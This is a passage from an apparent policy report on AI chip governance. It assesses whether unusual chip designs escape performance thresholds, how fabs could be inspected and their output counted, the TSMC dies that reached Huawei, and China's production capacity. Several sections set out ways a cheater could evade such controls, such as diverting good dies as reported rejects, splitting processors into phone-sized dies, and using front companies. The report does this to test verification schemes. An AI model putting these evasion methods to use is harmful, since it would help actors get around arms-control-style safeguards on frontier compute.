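| Intel Loihi 2 (neuromorphic) | Run small models, with some learning | Intel 4 (7 nm class) | Neither | Arguable | about 140 | about 1,800 |

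Definitions based on performance easily cover the TPU and Trainium3, which score far above the 4,800 threshold. Both are made with the same technologies as Nvidia's chips, including a new process node, HBM and advanced packaging.

**Groq.** Groq's LPU (language processing unit) is a better test because it lacks the features that monitors would look for. GlobalFoundries made the first version on a 14 nm process, several generations behind Nvidia's. The chip has no HBM. Instead it holds 230 megabytes of very fast memory among the calculating circuits. Groq's specifications give 750 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 188 trillion on 16-bit numbers, so there are two possible scores:

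- 8-bit: 750 × 8 = 6,000
- 16-bit: 188 × 16 = 3,008

The US rule uses the higher figure, 6,000, which puts Groq's chip well above the threshold. Its density is also high, at 6,000 ÷ 725 square millimetres, or about 8.3. The original 2022 rule would have missed the chip because it covered only chips with links of at least 600 GB/s, and the links in Groq's published design carry about 480 GB/s. The 2023 rule covered it without the Bureau of Industry and Security having to consider LPUs.

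The lack of HBM also makes large clusters unavoidable. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so a developer needs at least 305 LPUs just to hold it. Together they score 1.8 million TPP, seven times the treaty limit. Training needs far more memory, because the chips must also store the gradients, which show how to adjust each parameter, and running averages of earlier adjustments. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes for this model. That would require almost 4,900 LPUs, with a total score 115 times the limit.

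A design like this is harder for inspectors to identify at the factory, because it has the matrix circuits but none of the HBM that Scher and colleagues propose they look for. Monitors who watched only HBM suppliers would miss it.

**Cerebras.** Cerebras leaves the wafer whole instead of cutting it into dies, making a single chip of about 46,000 square millimetres with 44 gigabytes of memory spread across it. During training, separate cabinets store the parameters and stream them to the wafer, so the chip doesn't need HBM. Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which would give a TPP of 2 million. The advertised speed probably includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips, which don't count under the US rule. But even at an eighth of that speed, one wafer would have a TPP of 250,000, nearly the whole sixteen-H100 allowance.

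**A model fixed in hardware.** The start-up Taalas builds a model's parameters into a chip's circuits instead of storing them in memory. Its first chip runs one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the chip performs 2 × 8 billion × 17,000, or roughly 270 trillion, operations a second. If we count these as 8-bit operations, the TPP is about 2,200 and the density 2.7, both below the US limits. Both figures could be higher if the chip can serve several users at once.

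This is the clearest case of a data-centre chip that a performance rule might miss. The gap hardly matters for a ban on training, because the model built into the chip cannot be substantially retrained, and a customer who wants a different model needs different chips made. It would matter a great deal to a government that wanted to limit how widely people run a dangerous model, because somebody who had obtained the model could build it into chips that never appear on a registry.

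A **field-programmable gate array (FPGA)** is a chip whose circuits the buyer can rearrange after purchase. In principle, a buyer could get around a definition by turning an FPGA into almost any AI chip. But switches and spare wiring take up much of the silicon, which leaves less for computation. Matching the TPP of one H100 takes about fourteen units of Intel's AI-oriented model. Demand is low as a result. ServerNews reports that FPGA machines make up 3.2% of AI servers in 2025, with a forecast of 2.5% for 2026.

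**Photonic, analogue and neuromorphic chips.** An analogue chip represents numbers as voltages and resistances. Current equals voltage divided by resistance, so each component multiplies the voltage by the inverse of its resistance, and currents that meet in a wire add up. A photonic chip does something similar by dimming beams of light. Both can save energy, but their results are noisy, and training depends on many tiny adjustments that noise can obscure. Mythic's chip stores its numbers in flash memory, which also wears out if a program rewrites it constantly.

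Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells, which stay quiet until they receive a signal. These chips suit some sensing and control tasks, but today's language models keep nearly all of a chip's circuits busy, so they gain little from circuits that can sit idle. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of its Loihi 2 neuromorphic chips in one research machine. By Intel's figure, the machine's total speed is equivalent to only about ten H100s.

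So far, the unusual designs that can train large models score well above the performance limits. The easiest way to train on chips below a threshold is still to buy slower versions of ordinary hardware, such as the H20 or the processors in Fugaku, and a cluster limit covers both.

### Whether operations per second are still the right unit

All of this assumes that TPP measures what matters, and it is arguably getting worse at that. TPP is based on peak speed, which is a theoretical maximum, so two clusters with the same TPP could do quite different amounts of useful work. Meta reported using only 38–43% of peak speed when training its largest Llama 3.1 model, and badly optimised jobs may manage 10–20%. Chip designs also differ in how close they get. Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 90% for TPUs against 70–80% for GPUs, though these figures are much higher than Meta's,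 which suggests that the sources measure utilisation differently.

Differences in bit length also complicate the comparison. An H100 has the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16, but Meta's MTIA 400 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. Its TPP is therefore 48,000 at 8 bits and 72,000 at 4 bits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, which would make an MTIA 400 equal to about three H100s. Using its 4-bit TPP instead would make it equal to about four and a half.

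Memory bandwidth is a worse measure for comparing different kinds of chip. The January 2026 licensing rule counts only the bandwidth of DRAM, the kind of memory in an HBM stack. The first LPU has no DRAM, so its bandwidth under the rule is zero, although it can read its on-chip memory at 80,000 GB/s, about 24 times as fast as an H100 reads HBM. A later chip without DRAM and with a TPP just below 21,000 would meet both of the rule's limits for case-by-case review, however quickly it produced text.

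Scher and colleagues accept that HBM and other features affect training but argue that these matter less than the number of operations per second. Epoch AI gives a reason for this when it says that training is usually limited by arithmetic, which makes H100-equivalents more accurate for training than for other uses.

Peak speed also suits a cap on training because no chip can exceed it. The treaty's estimate that sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP assumes 50% utilisation. At 100%, they would still need a year. A new architecture might use its circuits twice as well, but it cannot perform more operations than those circuits allow. Peak speed therefore limits the regulator's most serious error, which is underestimating how quickly a developer could break the cap, while poor utilisation only makes a violation slower.

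Regulators could instead test each chip on a standard training job. This would measure useful work directly, but the result would depend on software, and a company that wanted a low score could supply bad software. A chip's design determines its peak speed, so an inspector can calculate it by counting the multiplying circuits and checking how fast they run.

The critics have a stronger case on running models, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic. The first LPU's score of 0.38 H100s is a poor guide to how fast it can answer a single user. Tom's Hardware cites a Deloitte projection that running models would take two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026. Limiting this use would require separate measures for different architectures, or at least a measure of memory speed that includes memory on the chip. Analogue and photonic chips would need a convention for what counts as an operation.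 Operations per second still look adequate for the narrower purpose of finding clusters that could train a frontier model.

### What a new design needs besides silicon

Even a chip with excellent specifications needs a lot of software before it can replace Nvidia's. Programmers need a compiler to translate their models into instructions for the chip, and carefully tuned routines for the most common calculations. Intel's Gaudi 3 had good specifications but immature software, and Intel cut the chip's 2024 shipment target by more than 30%, Tom's Hardware reports.

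A training run also needs a network that lets thousands of chips exchange results at every step. Google links up to 9,216 TPUs in a single system, and Amazon puts 144 Trainium3 chips in one of its largest servers, then connects the servers to each other. A start-up that has designed a good chip still has to build or buy such a network. The network also makes a training cluster harder to disguise as a collection of unrelated machines.

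Then somebody has to manufacture the chip in large numbers, and nearly everyone depends on the same few suppliers, as the next section explains. Money does not guarantee success either. Tom's Hardware describes several setbacks at very rich companies:

- Microsoft's first Maia chip never ran production AI services at scale. Its successor was about six months late, after OpenAI asked for design changes and members of the chip team left.
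- Tesla spent years on its Dojo training chip and then disbanded the team in 2025.
- Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of its own chips to run models for Facebook and Instagram, yet it agreed in February 2026 to buy millions more from Nvidia, which it still relies on for frontier training.

These obstacles may shrink. Meta plans a new chip roughly every six months. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has said that moving the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU. Google's Jeff Dean expects AI to cut the whole design cycle from around eighteen months to weeks. If he is right, a regulator who lists chips by name will fall behind even faster. But faster design affects a scheme that measures capacity much less, because wafers still take months to make and clusters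 still need buildings and power.

### Which alternatives have trained frontier models

Premise 3 is true of TPUs. Google has said in its model documentation that it trains its Gemini models on them, and these are frontier models. Other companies now use TPUs as well. Anthropic has arranged access to as many as a million, and 聯合新聞網's *ASIC伺服器鏈 業績添動能* describes the deal as capacity for training Claude models in 2026. That was a plan, so it does not show which models Anthropic went on to train on TPUs.

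Trainium is also a strong case, though fewer details are public. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic was using about 500,000 Trainium2 chips by October 2025. Each has roughly two-thirds of an H100's computing capacity, so together they could in theory pass 10^24 FLOP in under an hour. Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, but it has not published how much of any training run used each.

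Cerebras has shown that a chip without HBM can train language models, but on a much smaller scale. Its largest Cerebras-GPT model, released in 2023, has 13 billion parameters and took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The treaty would require approval for a training run of that size, which is one-fiftieth of the size it would forbid. There is no published example of a frontier model trained on LPUs, FPGAs, or photonic, analogue or neuromorphic chips, and a chip with its model fixed in hardware could not train one.

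The alternative chips that have trained frontier models are the ones most like Nvidia's GPUs. They need the newest process nodes, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, all of which come from a few factories.

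## Monitoring the factories instead of the designs

A fab has to make every new AI chip, even one that is missing from every official list. Before production starts, the fab turns the design file into a set of photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of circuits. The wafers then spend about three months on the production line. The fab's engineers therefore have the design long before any customer sees the chip. An inspector at the fab could see it then too, much earlier than an official who relied on product announcements would learn of the chip.

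New architectures have not changed this so far. TSMC, GlobalFoundries and Intel made eight of the nine chips in the last section's table, the exception being Mythic's small analogue chip. TSMC made all three that can train large models (Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3 and Cerebras's whole-wafer chip), as well as Taalas's chip with a built-in model. GlobalFoundries made Groq's first LPU and Lightmatter's prototype, and Intel made its own two. An inspector at GlobalFoundries' plant in New York State would have found Groq's LPU even without knowing that such chips existed.

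### The suppliers that rival designs share

Nearly every chip that can train a frontier model depends on a few companies:

- TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processor dies. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that only two or three plants ran the 5 nm process behind most AI chips. Google's and Amazon's newest chips have since moved to TSMC's 3 nm process.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix alone shipped about 60% of it in mid-2025.
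- TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging. Industry analysts put the capacity of its CoWoS lines at around 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expected more than 100,000 by the end of 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, see no alternative of comparable scale or yield.
- ASML is the only company that sells EUV lithography machines. It sold 48 in 2025 and has sold a little over 300 in total, each about the size of a bus.

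A chip designer can avoid using HBM, as Groq did, but still needs a fab. China is building its own version of this supply chain.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspections that would hold a fab to a maximum number of chips, or to authorised designs only. Allowing only authorised designs would largely solve the problem of new chips appearing, because a fab could not make an unfamiliar design until officials added it to the list of permitted chips. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty goes further. Its Article VIII restricts research on faster or more efficient AI chips and on better ways of making them, so few new designs should reach a fab at all.

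The drawback is the workload, since TSMC made nearly 12,000 different products for more than 500 customers in 2024. Officials could approve most of them based on size alone, but a slow approval process would still delay a lot of phones and cars.

### How many fabs matter

According to premise 4 of the objection, a scheme would have to track every fab. There are too many to watch closely. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, lists more than 1,500 plants and production lines, though many of them make products such as sensors, power components and LEDs. How many matter for AI depends on how old a manufacturing process a cheater would accept.

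| Processes covered | Fabs to monitor | Chip area for the same circuits | Energy for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm and newer | about 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 or 16 nm and newer | fewer than 24 in 2023 | about 6 times | about 4 times |
| 28 nm and newer | roughly 40 to 50 | about 12 times | about 14 times |

The 14 nm figure comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early plan for verifying limits on AI training. The other two figures are rough counts of the plants chipmakers have announced, counting each site once. Several new fabs have opened since 2023, so Shavit's number is probably a little low now.

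The area and energy columns combine TSMC's own comparisons of its processes. TSMC said that its 16 nm process packed in twice as many circuits as 28 nm and used 70% less power at the same speed. Moving from 16 to 7 nm gave 3.3 times the density and 65% less power, and moving from 7 to 5 nm gave 1.8 times the density and 30% less power. For 28 nm against 5 nm, that means:

- area: 2 × 3.3 × 1.8 ≈ 12
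- energy: 1 ÷ (0.30 × 0.35 × 0.70) ≈ 14

These are marketing figures, and they describe logic circuits, which have shrunk more than on-chip memory. But real chips roughly match them. Nvidia's V100, made on a refined 16 nm process, has a die the same size as the H100's and performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second at 300 watts. Eight V100s are needed to match one H100, and together they use eight times the silicon and 3.4 times the power.

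A large project would need far more wafers and power if its chips were made on an older process. The dies for 100,000 H100s fit on about 1,600 wafers, and the finished chips draw 70 megawatts. The same computing capacity at 28 nm would take about 19,000 wafers and nearly a gigawatt. An exporter that wants to keep its lead can therefore safely ignore a plant that offers a rival nothing more advanced than 28 nm.

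A treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to cover older fabs too. About 130 H100s could reach that ceiling in ninety days, and their dies come from little more than two wafers. Doing the same with 28 nm chips would take 1.3 megawatts and about 25 wafers, a tiny share of the tens of thousands that a typical 28 nm fab processes each month. A halt would therefore require inspectors at all forty or fifty plants, while a rule aimed at the largest training runs could be enforced with inspectors at ten or twenty.

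Inspectors could plausibly monitor even fifty plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, monitors more than 700 declared facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. Premise 4 is therefore wrong as stated, and the number of factories does not justify premise 5, that the tracking is infeasible.

The list of plants also has to stay complete. Shavit proposes finding new fabs by tracking deliveries of lithography equipment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes registering a much longer list of goods in three tiers. The first has the main tools, such as EUV machines, inspection equipment and chip-design software. The other two cover components and consumables, including photomasks and very pure gases, as well as machines for advanced packaging. Koopmanschap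 and Barten think a fab that could make frontier AI chips today would be too big and complex to keep secret, and they expect this to remain true for some years.

### From blank wafer to data centre

No one has run a monitoring system like this for chips, but the proposals share most of their steps. The example below uses illustrative quantities to show what each step has to achieve. Suppose a fab makes 10,000 wafers of H100-sized dies.

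1. The fab declares its equipment and how much it could make. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors use the floor area or the number of lithography machines to set an upper limit. An EUV machine that exposes 160 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time makes about 92,000 exposures a month. If each 5 nm wafer needs 14 of them, the machine can handle at most 6,600 wafers a month.
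2. Inspectors count wafers. The number of blank wafers delivered has to equal the number finished, broken, in storage or still on the line. Shavit suggests continuous video of the key machines. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, outlines a hypothetical system that adds instruments on the production line and permanent monitoring of the exits.
3. They work out the number of dies. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 63 whole dies of 814 square millimetres, so 10,000 wafers hold 630,000. The photomasks determine the layout, so inspectors can calculate this without counting by hand.
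4. Technicians test every die while it is still on the wafer and record the result by position. If 70% pass, 441,000 go on to packaging and the fab has to account for 189,000 rejects.
5. The packaging plant confirms how many dies arrived and joins them to their memory. An H100 uses five working stacks of HBM, so the memory makers' delivery records give a separate estimate of how many chips the plant could have finished.
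6. Technicians test the finished chips. If 5% fail, about 419,000 remain, each with a serial number in its circuits that inspectors can trace back to a wafer and a position.
7. The manufacturer ships the chips to a registered site, where staff check the serial numbers on arrival and take over responsibility.

If 1% of the dies disappeared along the way, 6,300 would be missing before accounting for yield losses, nearly 400 times the treaty's limit of sixteen chips. About 4,400 of them would work, and as a single cluster they would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than three days.

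To keep losses below sixteen dies in 630,000, the records have to be accurate to within one die in about 39,000. Balancing them to the nearest wafer isn't enough, since one wafer holds almost four times the limit. Dies can at least be counted individually. Inspectors at a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel could never be this precise, because they have to measure plutonium dissolved in liquids, with errors of around 1%.

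### Scrap

Rejected dies are probably the weak point in these accounts. A fab could divert 6,300 good dies without hiding any wafers, by counting them as rejects and reporting a yield of 69% instead of 70%. Outsiders would struggle to prove the figure false because yields vary from week to week.

The fab would then report 195,300 rejects. If the good dies were still among them, about one reject in 31 would work, and inspectors who retested 100 at random would have a 96% chance of finding a working one. If someone had already removed the good dies, the pile would be 6,300 dies short. Inspectors could easily catch a diversion of that size in either case.

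Random testing would rarely catch a theft of only sixteen dies. If they were still in the pile, a test of 100 rejects would find one of them less than 1% of the time. Inspectors would do better to count all the rejects and watch the fab crush them. The treaty takes roughly this approach to finished chips. Under Article V, a broken chip counts as a working one until the treaty's technical body has certified its destruction.

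Whether a die counts as a reject is also a commercial decision. An H100 die has 144 processing cores, and Nvidia sells it with 132 switched on so that a die with a few faulty cores is still usable. A die with only 100 good cores might be worthless to Nvidia but very useful to someone who can't buy H100s.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent for monitoring factories. For thirteen years, inspectors could wait outside the gates of certain missile plants, weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and x-ray some of them. It is encouraging that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other do this, but chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles. Sixteen H100 dies weigh about 24 grams and would fit on a postcard, so guards would have to search people as well as lorries.

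However, stolen dies alone don't make an AI cluster. To use sixteen H100 dies, a thief also needs about eighty stacks of HBM and a packaging company willing to join them to the dies. Monitoring several stages therefore helps, because a thief who gets past the inspectors at the fab must also get past those at the memory maker and the packaging plant.

### How the published schemes differ

Shavit, Scher and colleagues (in Article VI), and Al Ramiah and colleagues all want continuous records from the fab onwards, but they differ on what to count and what to do with the result.

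| | Shavit | Article VI | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where records begin | Production of AI chips at high-end fabs | Production of processors and HBM | Chipmaking tools and materials |
| Where they end | A directory of chip owners | Installation in a declared cluster | A registry of owners, locations and declared uses |
| When something goes missing | The last holder is responsible | AI chip production stops at plants that monitors can't track | Fines, lost licences, loss of supplies |
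| Limit on output | None | Optional annual limit | Quotas |

Shavit's plan, the least demanding, would count chips so that inspectors could later sample them and check what their owners had trained. It would exempt the few data-centre chips that individuals buy. The sampling depends on chips that keep secure logs of their own activity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a full version of such on-chip features would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, Ansari warns, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for governments to impose them. The counting does not have to wait for these features, because it needs cameras, clerks and serial numbers but no new kind of chip.

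Article VI treats factories more strictly than chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other, and the treaty's technical body would record each sale. Selling chipmaking equipment, even to another member, would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which includes the United States and China. Scher and colleagues explain that an AI chip lasts only a few years, while a fab can keep producing chips for much longer, including after its government has left the treaty. The annual limit on output is also meant to prevent a member from building up a large surplus of chips and then withdrawing.

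Al Ramiah and colleagues would use quotas to slow AI development directly, much as US officials set yearly quotas for the manufacture of controlled drugs. Chipmakers would record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, possibly a blockchain, and inspectors would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping data. The comparison matters more than the ledger, because a blockchain makes entries hard to change but can't reveal a batch that the fab never entered. They also suggest defining AI chips partly by benchmark results, but as discussed earlier, a company can lower a chip's score by supplying bad software.

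Koopmanschap and Barten count six of eight published proposals that would track chip production, but only three that would inspect fabs. The second count may be slightly too strict, since Al Ramiah and colleagues do describe surprise audits of production records. A scheme that relied on fabs' own reports would be easy to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends human inspectors, cameras and employee interviews to check for unauthorised production, along with inventory audits.

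### Telling an AI die from a phone die

TSMC makes phone processors and AI chips on the same processes, often in the same buildings. Scher and colleagues would look for HBM and matrix-multiplying circuits. Those features are enough to identify a finished AI chip, but a die on a wafer has no HBM attached yet, and phone chips have matrix circuits too. Apple advertises 35 trillion operations a second for the AI block in its A17 Pro phone chip. If those are 8-bit operations, the block's TPP is 280, less than a fiftieth of an H100's.

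Size is the easiest way to tell AI chips from phone chips on a wafer. The A17 Pro, a phone chip, covers about 104 square millimetres, while the H100, an AI chip, covers 814. A wafer holds roughly 600 A17 Pros, so its grid looks much finer than an H100 wafer's, even from a distance.

The layouts also differ. Under a microscope, an H100 die has large blocks along two edges for connecting to HBM, and one type of core repeated over most of the area. A phone chip has many different blocks, including ones for the camera, the display and slower memory. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors take samples partway through production, when they can still stop the batch.

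Someone determined to cheat could divide an AI processor into eight or so phone-sized dies. Inspectors who checked only the size would pass them. The layout would still reveal their purpose, because each die would be full of matrix units and have wide connections to its neighbours. The dies would also have to be joined in one package, and a packaging plant that ordered HBM for "phone chips" would look suspicious, since phones don't normally use HBM.

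These checks require access to information that chipmakers guard closely. An inspector who checks scrap learns the fab's yield, which TSMC keeps from competitors. Wafer counts show how much each customer is ordering months before its products go on sale, and a detailed look at a chip's layout reveals years of a designer's work. Baker notes that inspecting the chipmaking machines would be harder and more disruptive than inspecting chips soon after production, and could raise greater information security concerns.

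Some of this exposure is avoidable. The inspectorate could register a digital fingerprint of each approved set of photomasks, and a sealed computer at the fab could report only whether the masks in use matched. Cameras could send counts instead of pictures. Wasil and colleagues accept that inspectors' access may have to be limited to protect secrets. But inspectors with very limited access can't retest rejects or examine an unfamiliar die, so the parties would have to decide how much secrecy to give up.

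Politics may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. The most important fabs are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A treaty run by the United States and China would need Taiwan to cooperate, and probably to allow Chinese inspectors or Chinese-approved instruments into its most valuable factories. The three schemes include little detail on how that would work.

### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

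In the largest known leak from an advanced fab, TSMC filled an ordinary order for the dies and sent them to the customer who had paid for them. The leak did not involve missing wafers or false yields.

Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after noticing that one of Sophgo's orders matched the die in Huawei's chip. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, later estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei.

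That is more than 450 times as many dies as in the example above. Huawei's next chip, the 910C, combines two such dies and performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If nearly all of the dies worked and Huawei could get enough HBM, they would match the arithmetic speed of more than a million H100s.

TSMC had the design file, made the masks and must have known how many wafers it had shipped, but it apparently didn't know who would end up with the dies. An inspector who only checked that the fab's accounts balanced would have found nothing wrong.

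In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a due diligence rule for foundries, the companies that make chips to other firms' designs. Under it, officials presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or newer process is a controlled data-centre chip. The foundry can overcome the presumption if a trusted company designed the chip. BIS named 33 approved designers, and for a time it also accepted most others headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, as long as the foundry vetted them and reported on them every quarter.

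For other designers, a trusted company must package the chip and confirm that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. That company can be the foundry, if it does the work outside China, or one of 24 packaging and testing companies that BIS approved. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

Counting transistors quickly separates phone chips from H100s, without anyone having to reveal how the chip works. It is less reliable for unusual designs. Groq's first LPU would pass a transistor check because it has about 27 billion transistors, although its TPP of 6,000 is above the main export threshold. The ordinary thresholds still apply to such a chip, but they only work if the exporter calculates the TPP honestly.

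The rule largely answers the objection about new designs. A foundry can no longer assume that an unfamiliar advanced chip is harmless, and whoever wants it made has to show that it is. The rule would also have made Sophgo's order much harder to place, because Sophgo is Chinese and was not on the approved list. A front company in an allied country would have a better chance, at least until someone checked who owned it.

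Under a treaty like Scher and colleagues', the customer's name would matter less, because records would continue until the chips were installed in a declared cluster. A buyer that received nearly three million dies and never registered a working chip would stand out within months. Shavit's rule would have held Sophgo responsible for the missing dies as their last recorded holder. BIS's rule, by contrast, does not require anyone to confirm where an approved designer's chips are running after the designer receives them.

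### Halting production

If monitors can't track a plant's output, Article VI requires the plant to stop making AI chips until they can. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a production halt as the worst case that makes the rest of the scheme credible. They argue that governments could stop all the fabs, memory makers and packaging plants if necessary, because so few are involved.

It is easier to verify that a fab has stopped making chips than to count the chips it makes, at least when the fab closes completely. A working fab uses a lot of electricity around the clock, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests verifying a shutdown with satellite images and power readings. But closing TSMC's newest fabs would also cut off the supply of most new high-end phones and many computers.

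Governments could instead let the fabs run and ban only AI chips, which Scher and colleagues discuss as an alternative in case chips prove impossible to track. Inspectors would still have to stay in the fabs, because a line that makes phone chips can switch to AI chips as soon as it has the right masks, and the first wafers would be ready about three months later. But inspectors would no longer have to track millions of legal AI chips around the world, since any new AI die would be a violation.

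The cost would still be very large. TSMC told investors that AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue of about $122 billion, so it would lose more than $20 billion a year even at that level. Nvidia and other designers would lose far more, because they sell finished chips for many times what TSMC charges for the silicon. Existing AI services could keep running on installed chips, but the supply would shrink as those wore out. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep production going under supervision, because new chips are also useful for applications the treaty would allow.

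Halting production would not stop AI development by itself either. The chips already in use at the end of 2025 had the computing capacity of about 20 million H100s, so governments would still have to find them and check what they were being used for. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed to develop superintelligence. They do not recommend this, and it would require the consent of every government with an advanced fab, including those that have spent heavily to avoid depending on other countries' fabs.

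## Factories and countries outside the scheme

Inspectors can count wafers only in factories that a government lets them enter. China is the country best placed to make AI chips without inspection. It already makes AI processors in large numbers, and its companies are trying to replace nearly every foreign supplier that a monitoring scheme would rely on. They still make far fewer chips than Nvidia, mainly because they have no EUV machines and very little HBM of their own.

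### How many AI chips China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. That share is still a lot of chips: Koopmanschap and Barten, using the same data, attribute 1.12 million out of 20.2 million to China. If those are H100-equivalents, they have more than 500 times the capacity of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3.

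Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. That was partly because official exports of Nvidia's H20 had paused.

Huawei doesn't publish its output, so any comparison with Nvidia is rough. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. Two dies make one 910C chip, which is about 0.79 times as fast as an H100, so the planned dies would equal about 630,000 H100s. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that his company had shipped six million Blackwell dies in four quarters. If each is half of a B200, they equal about 6.8 million H100s. By these figures, Huawei's plan for 2026 comes to less than a tenth of the computing power Nvidia had already shipped, a gap that would remain even if both figures were well off.

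Huawei's individual chips are also slower than Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, a full system of 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips should perform 8 million trillion 8-bit operations a second, which makes each chip about half as fast as an H100. The 960DT, due in early 2027, should roughly match the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, Huawei plans two more generations, for 2028 and 2029, and expects each to be twice as fast as the one before. On that schedule, the 2029 chip would be as fast as four H100s. The 4-bit training speed of Nvidia's VR200, due at the end of 2026, should be nearly nine times the 960DT's 4-bit speed.

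A country whose chips are far behind Nvidia's can still have much more computing power than a halt would allow. Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them, and it says a single cluster will soon be able to hold 100,000. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, mostly to run its models. Together they would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. If DeepSeek used them for training instead, it could pass Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours.

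### Making them without EUV

SMIC makes nearly all of China's own AI processors and is the only Chinese company that mass-produces logic chips on a 7 nm-class process. TSMC began making 7 nm chips in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips.

SMIC is stuck there because of the light it prints with. Its best machines, called immersion machines, focus deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm through a layer of water. They can print lines about 38 nm wide in one exposure. ASML's standard EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can print lines of about 13 nm. The finest lines on a 7 nm chip are around 20 nm wide (the "7" is a marketing name), so SMIC has to split the pattern for one layer into several coarser ones, print them separately and line them up to within a few nanometres. This process, called multipatterning, takes more machine time, and each extra pass is another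 chance to ruin the wafer.

Errors hurt AI chips most because their dies are so big. SMIC does not publish its yields, but the Financial Times reported in early 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's 910C chips worked, up from 20% a year earlier. In the simplest model, defects land at random and one defect kills a die, so

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit area)

A 910C die covers about 6.65 square centimetres. At that size, a 40% yield implies 0.14 defects per square centimetre, and a one-square-centimetre phone chip made on the same line would have a yield of 87%. SMIC can therefore be a good supplier of phone chips but a poor supplier of AI chips. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, describes a teardown of a phone processor made on SMIC's newest process, which found that the circuits had become denser but the chip was still much less efficient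 than foreign rivals.

*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes manufacturing capacity as a tighter limit than chip design. SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and still couldn't meet demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.

Chinese chipmakers made fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips (presumably per month) in February 2026 and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). If they reached that target and used a quarter of the wafers for dies like the 910C's, at a 40% yield, each wafer would provide about 32 good dies. A year's output would equal roughly 3.7 million H100s, more than half of what Nvidia shipped in its first four quarters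 of Blackwell.

But HBM looks like the hardest part of the expansion for now. Each 910C needs eight stacks of it, so this output would take about 38 million stacks a year. China's main hope is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which has sent small batches of a fairly recent type, HBM3E, to Chinese chip designers for testing. Hess (2026) reports in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that the company planned to begin production even though only 20% to 30% of its output was usable. South Korean companies began selling the same type in 2024. People familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind the leaders, according to The Tribune's *China's CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*. But CXMT raised $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange in July and plans to expand in 2027. Huawei is also designing its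 own memory.

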